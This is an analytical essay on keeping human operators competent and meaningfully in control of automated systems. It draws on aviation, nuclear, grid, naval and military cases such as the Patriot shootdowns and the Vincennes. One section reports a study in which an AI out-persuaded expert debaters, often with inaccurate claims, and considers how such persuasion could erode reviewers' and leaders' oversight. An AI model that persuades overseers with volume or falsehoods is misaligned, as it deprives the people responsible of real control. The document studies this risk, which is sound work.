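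*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) discusses several other experiments. Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students in Turkey access to a chatbot while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students who had none, but 17% worse in a later exam where chatbots weren't available. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI help averaged 50% in a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without.

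Most of these people had failed to learn a new skill rather than lost one they already had, so the experiments are more relevant to recruits than to experienced staff. Many of the tests also came immediately after the help ended, so some of the effect could be the shock of losing that help.

How people use AI help seems to affect how their skills develop. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) let participants ask an AI for help with logic puzzles and varied the cost of asking. Participants asked more often when the cost was lower. Those who asked for help did worse once the help was removed, and those who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more. But participants chose whether to ask, so those who asked may have been less able or less motivated to begin with.

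Wu and colleagues also found that predictions based on people's results with AI overestimated how well they would do without it. A manager who judges a new caseworker by their AI-assisted work could make the same mistake and discover it only when the software fails.

In the experiment closest to a reviewer's job, people judged whether claims were true in sessions over several weeks, with AI help for part of each session. The help made them more accurate while they had it. Their accuracy before receiving help did not detectably improve from one session to the next, and their accuracy on new claims just after using the AI declined over the weeks. Karny and colleagues (2024), however, found that people benefited from AI while they had it and were neither better nor worse afterwards.

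### Offices, courts and command posts

There is much less evidence about government. Even in medicine, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The research on bail judges and child-welfare workers measured decisions that people made with software available, but did not test whether years of using the software had changed how well they decided without it.

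Deskilling is hard to measure in these settings. Nobody can confirm that a detained defendant would have committed a crime in the way a laboratory can confirm an adenoma. Agencies also tend to give new software to everyone at about the same time, which leaves no comparison group. Robodebt replaced checks that Australian compliance officers had made by hand, but there seems to be no published test of how well the department's staff could still make them when the scheme ended.

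Command posts are even harder to study, because no officer has ever had to recognise a real nuclear attack and any results from exercises are likely to be secret.

The studies of pilots are probably the best guide to which skills officials would lose, since both jobs require people to notice that something doesn't fit and work out why. But a caseworker can usually spend an hour on a difficult file or ask a colleague, so they may still be able to correct a problem they didn't notice at the start. A commander with 90 seconds to approve a strike is in much the same position as the captain who returned to the cockpit.

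A benefits office could measure deskilling with fairly little effort. Before introducing the software, it could test staff on a set of closed cases with known answers, then repeat the test every year with new cases and the software switched off. It would need about 300 answers each time to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80% right to 70%. Thirty caseworkers could provide those by judging ten cases each.

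## How can operators keep the competence to take over?

A yearly test would show a benefits office whether its caseworkers were losing skill, but it wouldn't restore the skill they had lost. Airlines, nuclear plants, electricity grids, air traffic control and navies have long had to keep staff able to do work that machines normally do. They differ a lot in how much practice they require and in what happens to someone who fails a test.

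### Flying by hand

Airline pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, advises airlines in *Flightpath Management* (2022) to encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, and perhaps entire flights. It says pilots should also practise with different aids switched off, including the automatic throttle and the display that shows them how to steer. The captain decides when this is safe, given the weather, the traffic and the state of the crew.

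An airline can ignore this advice, but some training is compulsory. American airline pilots must practise recovering from a stall and flying without reliable airspeed readings, the two problems that the crew of Air France 447 failed to handle. Relief pilots on long-haul flights may rarely handle the controls, so the FAA asks airlines to give them regular turns.

Pilots know many of the standard test exercises in advance, so passing them may not show how well a pilot would cope with a surprise. The FAA suggests adding unexpected tasks, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out with no automatic throttle, steering display or guidance from controllers. It also reports that pilots' errors in unusual events often come from weak reasoning, which fits what Casner and colleagues found in their simulator.

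The FAA warns against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number. That is reasonable, but without any minimum, a busy airline could let manual practice disappear. One answer is to set a performance standard instead of a number of hours, as the FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017) does for training.

Some evidence suggests that practice works. In a 2016 study, Haslbeck and Hoermann asked 126 airline pilots to fly an approach by hand in a simulator, and those with more recent practice flew more accurately. The groups also differed in rank and in the routes they flew, so practice may not explain the whole gap. Neither this study nor Casner's tested whether the FAA's advice has made pilots better.

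### Reactor operators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, is much stricter. Under the federal regulations in force in August 2026 (eCFR, *Licenses*), each operator is licensed for a particular plant and must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep the licence active. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to the controls.

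An operator could spend all of those shifts watching a reactor run steadily. The standard training programme therefore lists 27 operations and faults to practise, where they apply to the plant's design. Operators practise 12 of them every year, including a reactor start-up and a loss of coolant, and the other 15 every two years. One of the 15 is a malfunction of an automatic control system. Nobody would drain the coolant from a working reactor for practice, so operators rehearse such faults on a simulator that closely matches their control room. (The NRC can approve a different programme if a plant derives it from an analysis of the job.)

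Operators also take a practical test every year and a written examination every two years. The NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024) tells inspectors to check that operators who fail receive more training and pass a second test. If more than 20% of a plant's operators or crews fail, inspectors record a performance deficiency, though they don't normally treat it as a breach of the rules. They also look for tests that repeat too many old questions and for uncorrected simulator faults.

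Plants set and mark these tests themselves. Operators once also had to pass an examination run by the NRC during each six-year licence, but the NRC proposed dropping that requirement in May 1993, according to the Federal Register (1994). Leaving the marking to plants risks lenient marking, because a company that fails its own operators may be short of staff. The NRC can still run the examination itself if it loses confidence in a plant.

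It is hard to know how much these rules improve safety, because every American power reactor follows broadly the same ones, leaving nothing to compare them with. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. Regulators then demanded better training and simulators, and plants also changed their instruments, procedures and equipment. No American power reactor has melted down since, but it is unclear how much the training contributed.

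Some details may already be out of date, because a presidential order of May 2025 gave the NRC 18 months to finish rewriting its regulations (NRC, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*).

### Blackouts and lost radar

Grid operators practise restarting the system after a total blackout, although most of them will never have to do it. Most power stations need electricity to start, so operators begin with a few "black start" generators that don't. They then reconnect lines, customers and other power stations in small steps, because adding too much demand at once can bring the system down again.

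The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes the grid's reliability standards and certifies grid operators by examination. A certificate lasts three years, and operators renew it through further training, some of it in simulations. The standards also require yearly training in restoring the grid, two restoration drills a year in each coordinator's region, and a test of every black start generator at least once every three years.

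Testing the generators reserved for restarting the grid matters as much as training the operators. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, when the state came within minutes of a total blackout, many of these generators had failures. Even highly skilled operators would have struggled to restart the grid without them. More encouragingly, Spain's operators restored the whole transmission network in about 16 hours after the blackout of 28 April 2025, though one success can't show how much the drills helped.

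Air traffic controllers prepare for the loss of radar or radio. Without radar, they can keep aircraft apart using the positions that pilots report, but they need much larger gaps. European rules require refresher training in abnormal situations and a check of each controller's competence at least every three years. Controllers who have not worked a position for 90 days must requalify before returning to it.

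Real failures suggest that capacity can be a bigger problem than skill. When Britain's flight-plan software failed in August 2023, staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, a small fraction of normal traffic. More than 700,000 passengers suffered cancellations or delays. In April 2025, controllers guiding aircraft into Newark, near New York, lost radar and radio for up to 90 seconds. No aircraft collided, but several controllers took trauma leave. There were too few people to replace them, so the airport had to cut flights for weeks.

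### The Navy and the stars

In the late 1990s the US Naval Academy cut its full course in celestial navigation, which uses a sextant to work out a ship's position from the sun and stars. Satellite positioning was far more accurate and much easier to use. But an enemy can jam satellite signals, and the Navy resumed the training for ships' navigators in 2011. The academy brought back basic lessons in 2015.

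The lessons reportedly took about three hours, enough to introduce the method but not to make anyone good at it. A skilled navigator can use it to fix a ship's position to within a mile or two, which is accurate enough in mid-ocean but not in a narrow channel. There seem to be no public figures on how many officers could use it under pressure. The Navy could at least find teachers, because merchant navy colleges had never stopped teaching the subject.

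The Navy has better data on ship handling. After two collisions killed 17 sailors in 2017, it tested 164 junior officers in a simulator, all of them already qualified to take charge of a ship's bridge. Assessors had no concerns about 27 of them, some concerns about 108 and significant concerns about 29. The qualification was poor evidence of current skill, and the Navy learned this only because it gave the officers a test they had not rehearsed.

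### Taking these methods into government offices

Five elements recur in these programmes, though no programme has all five in a strong form. The table shows what each element could look like in three kinds of government work.

| Element | Benefits agency | Asylum office | Targeting cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected practice without the machine | One day a month with the software off | Some files read in full, without an AI summary | Some targets built from the original intelligence |
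| Realistic failures | A rule that flags the wrong families | A summary that omits a crucial answer | An outdated label on a building |
| A pass mark with consequences | Closed cases with known answers | Law and procedure only | Checking facts, but not weighing civilian deaths |
| Enough staff to work by hand | Enough for urgent claims, while existing payments continue | Enough for detained and vulnerable applicants | Enough for a much smaller number of attacks |
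| A fallback that still exists | Readable records and another way to pay people | Original recordings and transcripts | Maps, imagery and lists of protected sites that work offline |

Staff working by hand rarely need to match the machine's usual output. Reactor operators can shut the reactor down, controllers can keep aircraft on the ground, and grid operators can cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest. An office needs a similar plan for doing less. If 30 caseworkers at a benefits agency each supervise 200 automated cases a day, the agency would need about 162 people to handle the same 6,000 cases by hand at 37 each. It would be far cheaper to keep paying existing claimants during an outage and use the 30 caseworkers for new and urgent claims.

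**The benefits agency** is the easiest of the three to train. Wage records and tenancy agreements eventually show the right decision in many cases, so managers can build a fair test from closed files. A caseworker who fails could work under supervision until they pass, as a reactor operator does. The main obstacle is that managers would have to take people off live cases to practise even when short of staff, which is when they would be most tempted to skip it.

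**An asylum office** has no comparable set of correct answers to check its decisions against. Officials often never learn whether an applicant they refused was telling the truth, or what would have happened to one they accepted if sent home. Successful appeals reveal some mistakes, but only refused applicants appeal, and those with good lawyers are more likely to win.

The office could ask three experienced officers to decide 100 old files independently. If they all agreed on 60, those files could become test cases for new staff, but the test would leave out the 40 where judgement matters most. The officers might also agree on some of the 60 because they share a prejudice, and new staff who had to match their answers to pass could learn the same prejudice.

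Parts of the job have right answers, so an assessor can check whether an officer applied the correct legal test, used current information about the applicant's country and noticed that a summary contradicted the interview. Officers already need this last skill. When the British Home Office piloted a tool for summarising asylum interviews, it found that about 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. Actors could also play applicants so that officers can practise interviewing someone who is frightened or confused. But an officer could pass all of these tests and still misjudge whom to believe.

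A targeting cell can test its staff in military exercises, where the organisers know what is really in each building. The organisers could label a school as a barracks, leave a recent photograph of its playground in the files, and see who finds the photograph. This would test whether staff verify a target, but not whether they judge proportionality well, since experienced commanders can disagree about that. An assessor could still fail someone who ignored the civilians altogether.

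Operators may learn less from real attacks than they should. Annett and Giordano point out that the military may measure a strike's effects with the same data systems that informed the decision. If software misidentifies a family's lorry as a missile launcher and then analyses the wreckage, it could report a destroyed launcher, and everyone in the cell would wrongly conclude that they had been right. To catch such errors, armies would need other evidence, such as witness accounts and investigations by people who had no part in the attack.

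### Presidents and ministers

Most AI training is for the people who use the software, but the leaders they advise may have to act on its conclusions within minutes. Stanford University runs a short AI course for congressional staff, and the Pentagon's education strategy divides personnel into six groups by what they do with AI. Such training can teach an official what a false alarm rate means, or why a model trained on past wars might be wrong about a new war.

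A course taken two years ago may not help much in a crisis. In 2024 the Alan Turing Institute, reporting to British intelligence bodies, recommended offering leaders a short expert briefing immediately before any major decision that depended heavily on AI-assisted intelligence. The timing is sensible, but the briefings would be optional, and a leader in a hurry would probably skip them.

Another proposal is to train leaders through role play. In the game *Intelligence Rising*, players act as American and Chinese leaders deciding how to develop and use AI. Its designers could add a crisis in which an AI system wrongly predicts an attack, and see whether the players ask for the evidence behind the prediction. The system would have to be right in other rounds, or players would learn to reject whatever it recommended.

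Britain has also tried to make disagreement a normal part of defence planning. After the Iraq inquiry, the Ministry of Defence published *The Good Operation* (2018), a handbook that explains how to make a "reasonable challenge" to a plan. In 2022 the ministry set up an office that tests assumptions with war games and "red teams", groups whose job is to attack a plan. These methods could also be used to test AI advice, provided the red team can see the original evidence and the person in charge wants to hear objections.

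Training could also lead officials to trust AI too much if it teaches them only a little about it, a possibility raised by Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiments. This is a good reason to measure how officials make decisions before and after a course, instead of counting how many attend.

The reactor operators' system would not work for a president, because nobody can take a president off duty for failing an exercise. Even getting presidents to take part is hard. In *Ivy League*, an American nuclear exercise in 1982, a former secretary of state played the president while Ronald Reagan watched. A government could still require the advisers and duty officers who explain the AI's output to a leader to pass exercises, and to practise with whoever would really make the decision.

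### The cost of practice

If the 30 caseworkers spend one working day in 21 without the software, each handles 4,037 cases a month instead of 4,200. To make up the difference, the agency would need 1.2 extra posts, which would cost about £60,000 a year at £50,000 each.

If practice is useful only in a serious failure, and one happens every ten years, it would have to prevent £600,000 of harm each time to pay for itself. HMRC wrongly stopped Child Benefit for more than 8,000 people. If practised staff had spared half of them, preventing £150 of harm per person would have been enough. The real benefit could be much smaller, since skilled staff can't help if nobody shows them the cases.

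Practising on live cases can also harm claimants. If caseworkers are wrong 5% of the time with the software and 10% without it, a monthly practice day for 30 people adds about 55 wrong decisions. The agency could avoid most of these by comparing each unaided decision with the software's answer before acting on it, and having a colleague review any disagreement. Staff would still get the practice, but some claimants would wait longer. Practising on closed cases would avoid this harm, but staff who know a case is closed may take less care.

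Practising decisions by hand during a battle could leave soldiers without support, so a targeting cell should practise between operations. Airlines moved their most dangerous exercises into simulators for a similar reason, after crews died practising engine failures in real aircraft.

### Skills that aren't worth keeping

Critics of manual practice can reasonably question the value of preserving a skill that a machine has made obsolete. Few people would want tax officials to practise long division in case their calculators fail, because a second calculator is cheaper and more accurate. For many tasks, an independent backup system may also be better than a trained person.

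A manual skill is worth keeping if the work can't safely stop, a person can do it well enough in the time available, and no independent backup would do it better. It may also be worth keeping if people need it to recognise when the machine is wrong. Celestial navigation arguably passes the first test on a warship, but the Navy also has to consider inertial navigation, which tracks a ship's movements without outside signals and works under cloud.

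New American rules for reactors apply a similar idea. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes an optional, less prescriptive route to a licence, which the NRC published in final form this spring. The rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, separate "interaction-dependent" plants from "self-reliant" ones, whose designs meet criteria for handling accidents with less reliance on operators.

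eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* gives the requirements for operators at self-reliant plants. The plant proposes how often to retest them, and the NRC must approve the programme. Operators who fail still come off duty until they have retrained and passed. Every plant of either kind must also let operators start a shutdown immediately from where they work. This is a sensible way to reduce training without abandoning it, provided the NRC is right about which designs can look after themselves.

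An agency could review its own work in the same way. Benefits caseworkers probably don't need to calculate payments by hand, because a second program can check the arithmetic. But they need to be able to work out from wage slips, letters and a phone call whether a family still lives in the country, because a second program using the same faulty travel records would make the same mistake.

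## What can humans still decide when the machine is faster or better?

Practice can keep people able to take over from a machine, but no training will let a sailor assess an incoming missile in two seconds, or let a caseworker add much to software that is right 999 times in 1,000. Speed and quality are separate problems, because a machine can make faster but worse decisions than people, or better ones when there is no need to hurry.

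### Missile defence on automatic

Some weapons that can fire without a person approving each shot have been in service for decades. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, gives three examples: the Phalanx gun and the Aegis combat system, both on American warships, and the US Army's Patriot missile batteries.

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system detects and classifies an object, but an operator must authorise the launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by a psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are also friendly aircraft, so the Army's guidance in 1984 was not to use automatic mode. The guidance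 changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's ballistic missiles left too little time for an operator to work through each step.

A large attack is the best reason to have an automatic mode. Suppose ten missiles appear 25 km from a ship, travelling towards it at 700 metres a second. They would hit in about 36 seconds. An operator who spent five seconds on each could approve only seven interceptions, even if the interceptors took no time to arrive. Hawley strongly criticises how the Army used automatic mode, but accepts that some attacks require it.

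### Patriot in 2003

On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery's crew. The Tornado's transponder should have identified it as friendly, but had probably lost power without the airmen knowing. The Patriot crew fired and killed both airmen.

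The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The crew had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew also had limited information about other aircraft in the air.

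Commanders then tried to restore human control by keeping launchers on standby. Soon after, radar interference made the system display a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order caused a launch. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

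Patriot also did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and that none of them caused damage. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or about one in every 20,000. But those two made up 18% of the 11 American engagements, according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. When friendly sorties outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a very rare mistake accounts for a large share of engagements.

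The crews were poorly prepared to catch such mistakes. The Army's own inquiry criticised training based on "rote drills" and called the system too lethal for crews with so little training. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said some of the skills officers needed to track aircraft had "atrophied" after 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control.

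### The Vincennes in 1988

The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988 they were fighting Iranian patrol boats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai. They shot the airliner down on a designated commercial airway, killing all 290 people on board, according to *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*.

The Navy's investigation, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly measured the airliner's slow speed and climb. The crew misread the data and concluded that the aircraft was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter, and the captain ordered the launch of two missiles. The investigators thought that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role.

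An automatic mode would not necessarily have spared the airliner. Aegis had the correct altitude and speed, but whether it fired would have depended on the rules people had given it. Waiting also had risks. A year earlier, Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark, whose crew had not fired in defence.

A separate check might have helped in both the Patriot and the Vincennes shootdowns, although someone who studied only the Patriot cases would want more human control, not less, and the Vincennes alone would suggest the opposite. The Patriot crew needed a wider view of the air traffic, and the captain of the Vincennes needed someone to reread the altitude on the screen.

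### Deciding in advance

When there is no time to judge each shot, people can still decide beforehand where a weapon may fire, for how long, at what kinds of target, and who can shut it down. A captain who expects an attack might let the ship's system fire by itself for the next 20 minutes at objects within 25 km that are heading for the ship and are either supersonic or skimming the sea. Flight 655, flying slowly at 13,500 feet, would have been outside those limits. A subsonic fighter diving at the ship would also be outside them, so the captain would still have to decide whether to fire at it.

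Setting limits like these is a real decision if the captain knows what is likely to come within them and would have set different ones near, say, a busy fishing ground. Patriot's limits in 2003 would fail this test. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the British inquiry thought they should have been much tighter, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The return route for aircraft also took no account of where the Patriot batteries were. The people who set the criteria and the route had much longer than a minute to think, and different decisions could have saved the Tornado.

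Advance decisions are harder for some of the weapons in development. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under-secretary for research and engineering, told senators about a planned space-based interceptor that might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, The Cipher Brief reports. If satellites take up to a minute to detect the launch, that leaves as little as 30 seconds for both the decision and the interceptor's flight. A president would in effect have to decide before the launch which rockets to destroy. A mistake could destroy a rocket carrying a satellite and start a war, so it would be much safer to switch the system on only in a declared emergency.

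In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) proposes varying how people exercise authority over an AI system as the pace of fighting and the risk of escalation change. People would approve some actions, supervise others, and at times work "near the loop" by shaping the system's thresholds and aims. This is sensible in principle, but frequent changes would create more opportunities for the mistake that led to the loss of the F/A-18, when an officer either didn't know or forgot which mode his batteries were in.

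### A five-second minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if a mission required it, but Congress would have to be notified. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

The group bases the number partly on a laboratory study of how long drivers need to understand a traffic scene. It interprets the research as showing that people understand almost nothing useful in less than about three seconds and gain little after about seven. But an operator choosing a target may have to work out whether someone is surrendering, which probably takes longer than noticing where the other cars are.

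The proposed five-second minimum would also be too short by the group's own argument that an operator can't process and override a recommendation when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less. The group says the crew that shot down the Tornado had under ten seconds. The British inquiry's figure of about a minute is probably more reliable, since the inquiry had witness statements and shared information with the American investigators. If that figure is right, the crew fired despite having about 12 times the proposed minimum.

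The rule would exempt a ship under missile attack, where seconds are scarce, but it would cover many attacks in which an operator could take several minutes. In those attacks, a commander might treat the five-second minimum as enough. The Israeli officer who described spending about 20 seconds on each target would have taken four times the minimum.

The group intends human approval to be the norm, so Congress should also specify that the weapon will not fire if the operator does nothing within the five seconds.

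The proposal's best feature is that commanders would have to justify removing people from a decision, and Congress would be told. The group admits that a five-second minimum would not guarantee meaningful oversight. Congress could keep the reporting requirement but set a separate minimum for each weapon, based on how long trained operators take to catch planted errors.

### When the software is nearly always right

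Extra time doesn't help much if the reviewer has nothing to add. Suppose software makes one mistake in every 1,000 benefit decisions, and a reviewer catches half of them. The review reduces total errors only if the reviewer wrongly overturns fewer than about one in 2,000 correct decisions. If the software's mistakes are ten times as harmful as the reviewer's, the limit is about one in 200, which is still demanding. A reviewer who checks 30 files a day would see one of the software's mistakes about every 33 working days.

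A reviewer can still add facts that the software lacks, such as what a claimant says on the telephone, and can refuse to carry out an unlawful policy. The first advantage will shrink as software gains access to more records and can interview claimants itself.

### An adviser that wins arguments

Both contributions depend on the reviewer's ability to resist a bad argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The researchers came mainly from Oxford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

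In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. They did not know which they were talking to. The table shows how much each persuader changed opinions, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
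| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The debaters had helped choose the topics, had researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000. Their coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI increased donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

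The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and about 12 with them. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were very poor at noticing when their partner had made things up.

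These participants were members of the public discussing politics. An official with a case file, relevant training and responsibility for the result might be harder to persuade. The researchers also told the AI to persuade, whereas an agency could tell its software to present both sides.

The effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 in participants who answered again five to ten months later. That may be reassuring about a single conversation long before an election, but a reviewer usually decides a case on the same day, when the effect is strongest.

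A reviewer who tried to check every claim would soon fall behind. At two minutes each, 37 claims would take 74 minutes to check, while the typical conversation lasted 14. In 14 minutes, a reviewer could check seven claims picked at random and, if only one of the 37 were false, would have a 19% chance of finding it. It is better to ask which facts would reverse the decision and look those up in the original records. This works well if the outcome depends on whether somebody boarded a plane, but badly for a long forecast of how an enemy government will behave, where there may be no single decisive fact.

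An agency could also limit how much its software writes. That would help, but the slowed AI was still about as persuasive as a coached elite debater, so reviewers should form their own view of the evidence before reading any of the software's arguments.

### The case for delegating

Some people argue that a government owes the public the best decisions it can make, so it should give a decision to machines wherever they prove better at it. Suppose officers wrongly hit civilians in 10 of every 1,000 attacks and software does so in 6. Keeping the officers means four more such attacks in every 1,000, and the victims' families would take little comfort in knowing that a human made the mistake. The passengers on Flight 655 died because people misread a machine that was right, and most of the bail judges who overruled an algorithm made outcomes worse. A government can also withdraw faulty software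 everywhere in a day, but it can't easily retrain every judge.

It is hard to prove that a machine is better at avoiding rare disasters. To be 95% confident that a defence system would shoot down friendly aircraft less than once in 20,000 sorties, testers would need about 60,000 sorties without such an error. That is more than coalition aircraft flew in the 2003 campaign, and conditions in the next war would be different. Simulations can supply more cases, but only of situations that somebody has imagined. Proof is much easier for benefit decisions, because an agency makes thousands of them.

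### The case for keeping people at some cost

Others would keep people in charge of some decisions even if this led to more mistakes. Democracies don't choose their leaders by examination, and many keep juries without proof that they are more accurate than judges. People accept these arrangements partly because of who decides. Fellow citizens who hold the power to imprison can be questioned, shamed and replaced, and they can refuse to use that power for a tyrant.

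Suppose human judges would wrongly detain 12 people in every 1,000, and software would wrongly detain 10. A country could reasonably decide that keeping this power with people is worth the two extra mistakes. That choice would be hard to justify to the two extra people detained, who never agreed to be detained for it. The argument for keeping the decision with people is also weaker for missile defence, where the extra mistakes kill people and nobody gets a hearing.

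The public gains little if a judge merely signs whatever a persuasive machine recommends. Having a person give the order doesn't ensure accountability either. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had given the "ready" order, although Hawley thought crews had done what the Army trained them to do. After Flight 655 was shot down, the defence secretary ordered an administrative censure withdrawn, according to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). People who want to keep humans in charge for the sake of legitimacy therefore also need to reform how institutions assign blame.

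### The case for setting goals and limits

A third group wants people to set the aims and limits and machines to handle individual cases. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, defends a version of this view in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He argues that a last-minute human override is the least reliable way to correct a military AI system.

Santoro gives the example of a report that links a threat to a white van. Soldiers then see a white van, which could carry explosives or a family, and look for clues in its movements and timing. Santoro argues that if those clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers could in principle build them into a model. If the situation is too new for the model, a tired soldier with seconds to decide is unlikely to do better.

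Any rule for firing at vans must also balance the risk of missing a threat against the risk of killing civilians. Santoro wants political and military leaders to set that balance in advance, because soldiers under fire would each set it differently. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was failing, instead of second-guessing each shot. The people who designed, bought, tested and deployed the system would also bear responsibility, depending on whether they had been careless or had made an honest mistake.

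Santoro's argument is persuasive when the operator knows nothing that the system doesn't. But a soldier who has just spoken to the van's driver has extra information, and can sometimes wait for a better view. Santoro's plan also depends on operators staying alert for failures that may happen once a year. An Army general described Patriot crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley thinks people are very bad at this kind of monitoring.

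Bad limits can also do widespread damage. Ministers and officials set the rule for Robodebt, and software applied it to hundreds of thousands of people. If leaders rely on a highly persuasive AI system to tell them what limits to set, they may have no more real control than the reviewer who signs its recommendations.

### Facts and values

The disagreement between these positions is partly about how people and machines perform, which researchers can test, and partly about what a government owes the people it affects.

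| Question | Kind | How to make progress |
|---|---|---|
| Will the machine still do better in unfamiliar conditions? | Fact | Trials in new places, with opponents trying to fool it |
| Do reviewers correct more errors than they add? | Fact | Planted errors and correct cases |
| Do supervisors notice a general failure in time? | Fact | Unannounced faults in exercises |
| How many extra errors is a human decision worth? | Value | Public debate and a vote |
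| Do people have a claim to a human decision that is no more accurate? | Value | The same, with a voice for those affected |
| Who should answer for a machine's mistake? | Mostly value | Law that assigns responsibility in advance |

If everybody agreed on the facts, and a machine had proved better than people at every kind of case, people who favour delegation would let it decide them all. Those who favour human goals and limits would do much the same, but would insist that people still choose how to balance one harm against another. Those who put legitimacy first would keep judges in charge of detention, because their argument does not depend on judges being more accurate.

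If the machine instead proved worse than people, all three groups would keep it away from the final decision in most cases. They would still disagree about attacks that come too fast for anyone to assess, when a worse machine may be the only defence.
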